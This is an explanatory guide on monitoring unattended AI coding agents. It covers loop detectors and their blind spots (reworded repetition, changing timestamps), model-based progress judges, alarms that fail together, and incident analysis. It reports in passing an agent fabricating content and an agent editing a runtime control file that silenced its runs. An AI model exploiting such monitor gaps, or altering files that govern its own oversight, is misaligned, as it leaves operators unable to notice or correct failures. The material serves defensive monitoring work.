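The rules differ considerably. OpenHands' *agent stuck detector* is part of an open-source coding agent, OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* covers the framework Wu's system uses, and OpenRouter's *doom loop detection* belongs to a toolkit for building agents. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a research runtime, and *The cognitive companion* (2026) gives the default limit in the LangGraph framework.

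| Software | What counts as stuck | On by default? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | The same action with the same result 4 times, or with an error 3 times, and three other patterns | Yes | It can halt the run |
| OpenClaw | The same call 10 times, or 20 times with the same result | No | It warns at 10 and blocks at 20 |
| OpenRouter | The same call, web search or text, up to a limit the developer sets | No | It can warn the model, block the call, stop the run or use a stronger model for one turn |
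| Research runtime | 5 identical calls in a row | Yes | It reminds the model |
| LangGraph | 25 steps of any kind | Yes | It ends the run |

OpenClaw has one guard that is on by default. When a conversation gets too long, the runtime shortens it and tries again. If the agent then makes the same call three times with the same result, OpenClaw ends the run.

None of these detectors would have found the hidden block on the second night, because a waiting agent makes no calls to count. It is less clear whether they would have found the empty run on the first night. If the agent fetched the same list of bug reports every half hour and edited its plan in between, the edit would end the streak in the research runtime. OpenRouter would keep counting, since calls to other tools don't reset its count. OpenHands compares the agent's stated reasoning as well as its action, so it would probably miss the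 repetition if the agent worded its reasoning slightly differently each time.

OpenRouter lists similar gaps in its own detector. It misses loops in which the model repeats the same idea in different words. It also misses loops in which the model adds a new timestamp to each call, unless the developer specifies which inputs matter.

Detectors can also stop useful work. If an agent checks a 90-minute test suite every 2.4 minutes and the response is always "running", OpenClaw's rule would block the agent after 20 checks, or 48 minutes. OpenClaw's documentation suggests raising the limits or turning off the detector that causes the false alarms.

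Microsoft's Agent Framework uses a model to judge progress instead. In a set-up called Magentic, a manager agent directs several specialists. After each round, the manager records whether they have met the request, whether they are in a loop, and whether they are making progress. Too many rounds without progress cause a reset and a new plan. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced the stable Python release in July and gave example limits of three stalled rounds and two resets. A model can recognize a loop even when the wording changes, but it can also mistake the specialists' fluent reports for progress.

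The recovery can leave an agent waiting for approval. According to Microsoft, the version for its .NET platform asks a person to approve plans by default, including a new plan after a stall. An agent that stalls at 2 a.m. could detect the stall, write a new plan, and then wait until morning for someone to approve it. For unattended runs, the company running the agent has to turn this setting off or send the request to someone on call.

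### Reading the output on a schedule

People still need to read what the agent produces, since that is how most of Wu's silent failures were found. Wu's weekly half-hour review covered unnecessary alerts, late messages, how much useful information the messages contained, and the quality of the answers. Each week, the company could have a different developer read three nights of summaries and open the code behind a few of the claims.

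Wu also had a model review the previous day's output every morning. The model found real problems, including a fabrication. But it had a wrong file path, and because it was given only a sample of the text, it falsely reported that a message was cut off.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a later, more careful version of this reviewer. It filters the output with fixed rules first, requires the model to cite evidence, and can't change anything in the system. It still caused ten silent failures during development. One connection that should have enforced its findings did nothing, and twice it reported with confidence that a working safeguard was failing. An automatic reviewer can cover more text than a person, but it needs sabotage tests like any other check.

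### How the alarms failed

In three of Wu's incidents, the monitoring failed along with the system or had nothing to detect.

The gateway, which carries messages between the agent and its users, was down for nine hours. Three alarms failed to report the outage. A filter for quiet hours suppressed both alert channels, including the one reserved for emergencies. A program that monitored the gateway logged a warning but notified nobody. A restart script reported success without checking that the gateway was working again.

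Three alarms provide much less protection if they share a weak point. If each independently misses 10% of outages, all three miss only one outage in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if a single filter suppresses every alert for eight hours a night, and outages are equally likely at any hour, a third of outages start with no alarm, and a fourth alarm behind the same filter wouldn't change that.

In another incident, a watchdog script stopped working for seven days. A text-processing command on the Mac crashed on an invalid character, and the script was set to quit at the first error. Nobody noticed because no other program checked that the watchdog was still running. The watchdog now updates a file on every run, and an independent job raises an alarm if the file gets too old. Wu also gave watchdogs an alarm for their own crashes, but this can't replace the independent job, because the Mac's old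 command shell once disabled such an alarm without showing an error.

In the third incident, 13 hours of blank replies followed the agent's note in HEARTBEAT.md. According to OpenClaw's *HEARTBEAT.md template*, users who don't want periodic checks should leave that file empty or include only comments. No component had failed, so alarms on individual components had nothing to detect. An hourly test question would have received a blank reply within the first hour. Wu now prevents the agent's file tools from writing to any file that controls the runtime.

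These incidents support a general rule that an alarm must not depend on what it watches. Silence is reassuring only if the alarm would have gone off during a failure. Suppose the agent fails on one night in 25. If an independent alarm detects 90% of failures and never goes off by mistake, the chance that a silent night hid a failure is

(0.04 × 0.1) / (0.04 × 0.1 + 0.96) ≈ 0.004,

or about one in 240. If the alarm stops whenever the agent does, every night is silent and the chance is still one in 25.

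To apply the rule, the company can list everything an alert needs to reach a person: a machine, a network, a login, a message channel and perhaps a model provider. At least one alarm should share none of these with the agent, and the agent shouldn't have permission to edit that alarm's settings.

The alarm then needs a check too, and so would that check. To avoid an endless chain, two monitors in different places can check each other, so a failure goes unnoticed only if both fail at once. The company can also withhold the expected message once a month to confirm that the outside service still responds.

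### After someone finds a silence

Before repairing a silent failure, the company should save the logs and find out when the failure began, because the start time determines how much work it affected.

The failure started after the last result that someone can verify as correct and no later than the first one they can show to be bad. The first error message is a poor guide to when it started because there may not be one. If the fault persisted once it began, the company can check the middle night of the period, then the middle of whichever half contains the start, and so on. This finds the start among 60 nights in at most six checks. If the fault was intermittent, the company has to check every night.

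Detailed run records make each check quicker. *AI agent observability*, a guide from Sentry, which sells monitoring software, describes an open standard for recording each agent run, model call and tool call. These records can show, for example, the last search that returned real bug reports.

The next task is to list everything that relied on the bad output. On the third morning, the agent reported to the support team that no urgent bugs were open, and the team may have repeated this to customers. The agent may also have saved the claim to its memory, where a later run could treat it as a fact. Fixing the search won't correct either problem, so someone has to contact the customers and delete the memory.

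Only then can the company look for causes, and there are usually several. Wu's incident reports separate a trigger, which starts the failure, an amplifier, which spreads it, and a concealer, which hides it. Applied to the second and third nights, and to Wu's dead watchdog, the division looks like this:

| Incident | Trigger | Amplifier | Concealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden block | An installation needs approval | One request stops the whole night's work | The prompt appears only in an empty office |
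| Masked tool failure | The tracker uses "P1" instead of "urgent" | The agent treats an empty list as an answer and passes it on | Nobody compares the list with the tracker |
| Dead watchdog | A text contains an invalid character | The script quits at the first error | No other program checks the watchdog |

Fixing the trigger is usually the easiest repair and the least useful. If the company corrects the label "urgent", the next wrong label will cause the same failure. Wu reports that failures recurred only after repairs to the trigger alone. Fixing the amplifier limits the damage from unforeseen triggers, and fixing the concealer shortens the time the next failure goes unnoticed.

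*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similar record that follows a fault from its origin through its spread and detection to its consequences. The paper also examines a set of failed agent runs that other researchers had labeled by the agent responsible. In 45% of the hand-crafted cases, the model provider's content filter crashed the run, and the runtime then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Labeling only the responsible agent misses the runtime's part in these failures.

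An incident record should also include how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. If customers keep finding failures before the alarms go off, the alarms are set to monitor the wrong signals.

### From a repair to an automatic check

A repair changes one place in the code, while the mistake behind it can occur anywhere. Wu's example of a missing line that reappeared in eight scripts within two days shows how quickly this can happen. Wu describes three stages, which the company could apply to the label problem:

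1. Repair the fault by changing "urgent" to "P1" in the agent's instructions.
2. Write a general rule that every search must use labels from the tracker's own list.
3. Have the runtime enforce the rule by rejecting any search with an unknown label.

The rule alone helps only when the person or model writing the next search remembers it. By the end of the study, Wu had written 23 rules and 14 automatic scans. The lack of recurrences after a scan is encouraging, but some scans were only a few weeks old, and each detects only the patterns its author described.

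A repair can also be worse than the original fault. Wu once added a shared function that retried failed commands, but its error reporting silently stopped twenty scripts partway through. Wu therefore tries to remove an equivalent mechanism before adding a new one. The company should run a sabotage test on every check it keeps and repeat the test after changing the software around it.

### How much monitoring an agent deserves

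Few agents need all of this. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, by authors from research institutes, non-profits and companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, bases the amount of monitoring an agent needs on three factors. Stakes are how serious a failure could be. Reversibility is how easily someone could undo it. Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering things between sessions.

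The framework gives examples but no scores, so the judgement is up to the operator. For three agents, it might come out like this:

| Agent | Stakes | Reversibility | Affordances | Reasonable monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizes meetings | Low | Easy to correct | Fixed steps, no memory | A count of runs and a monthly reading |
| Fixes bugs overnight on its own branch | Moderate | Version control can undo the edits | Chooses tools and works for hours | A watchdog, a missing-message alarm, a known task and a weekly reading |
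| Issues refunds | High | The money may be gone | Uses payment tools and customer data | The same, plus a check before each payment and a person on call |

The framework is about harm from an agent's actions, so it can underrate the risk of an agent that fails by doing nothing. For example, a backup agent only copies files, which is harmless, and a duplicate copy is easy to delete. But if the agent silently stops for 60 days and the disk then fails, nobody can recover the lost data. For unattended agents, the company should apply the first two factors twice, once to a wrong action and once to a long period of inactivity.

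*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports that having a second model judge every step costs more than running the agent itself. A much simpler check, on whether the run had completed its task, caught all seven runs in which the agent had silently given up. Dubey's statistical monitors caught only one of three fabrications. Both samples are tiny, but they fit the general pattern that missing work is easier to detect than false content.

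A common compromise is to run a light check on everything and a full review on whatever it flags. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic reduced the computing overhead of its classifiers for harmful content from 23% to about 1% this way. Suppose the light check uses 1% as much compute as the agent it monitors and flags 5% of steps, while a full review of every step would use 120%. Together they use 1% + 0.05 × 120% = 7%. However, this approach misses some failures. If the light check flags 80% of bad steps and the full review catches 90% of those, the two catch only 72%.

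Staff time is harder to save. Ten alarms, each with a 2% chance of going off wrongly on a given night, produce about one false alarm every five nights. Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer security, where analysts get thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important ones. Prometheus recommends having as few alerts as possible, basing them on problems users would notice, and never waking someone who can do nothing about the problem. For the overnight agent, an open approval request or a failed known task justifies a phone call at night if someone can act on it. A slow tool or an unusual token count can go in the morning report.
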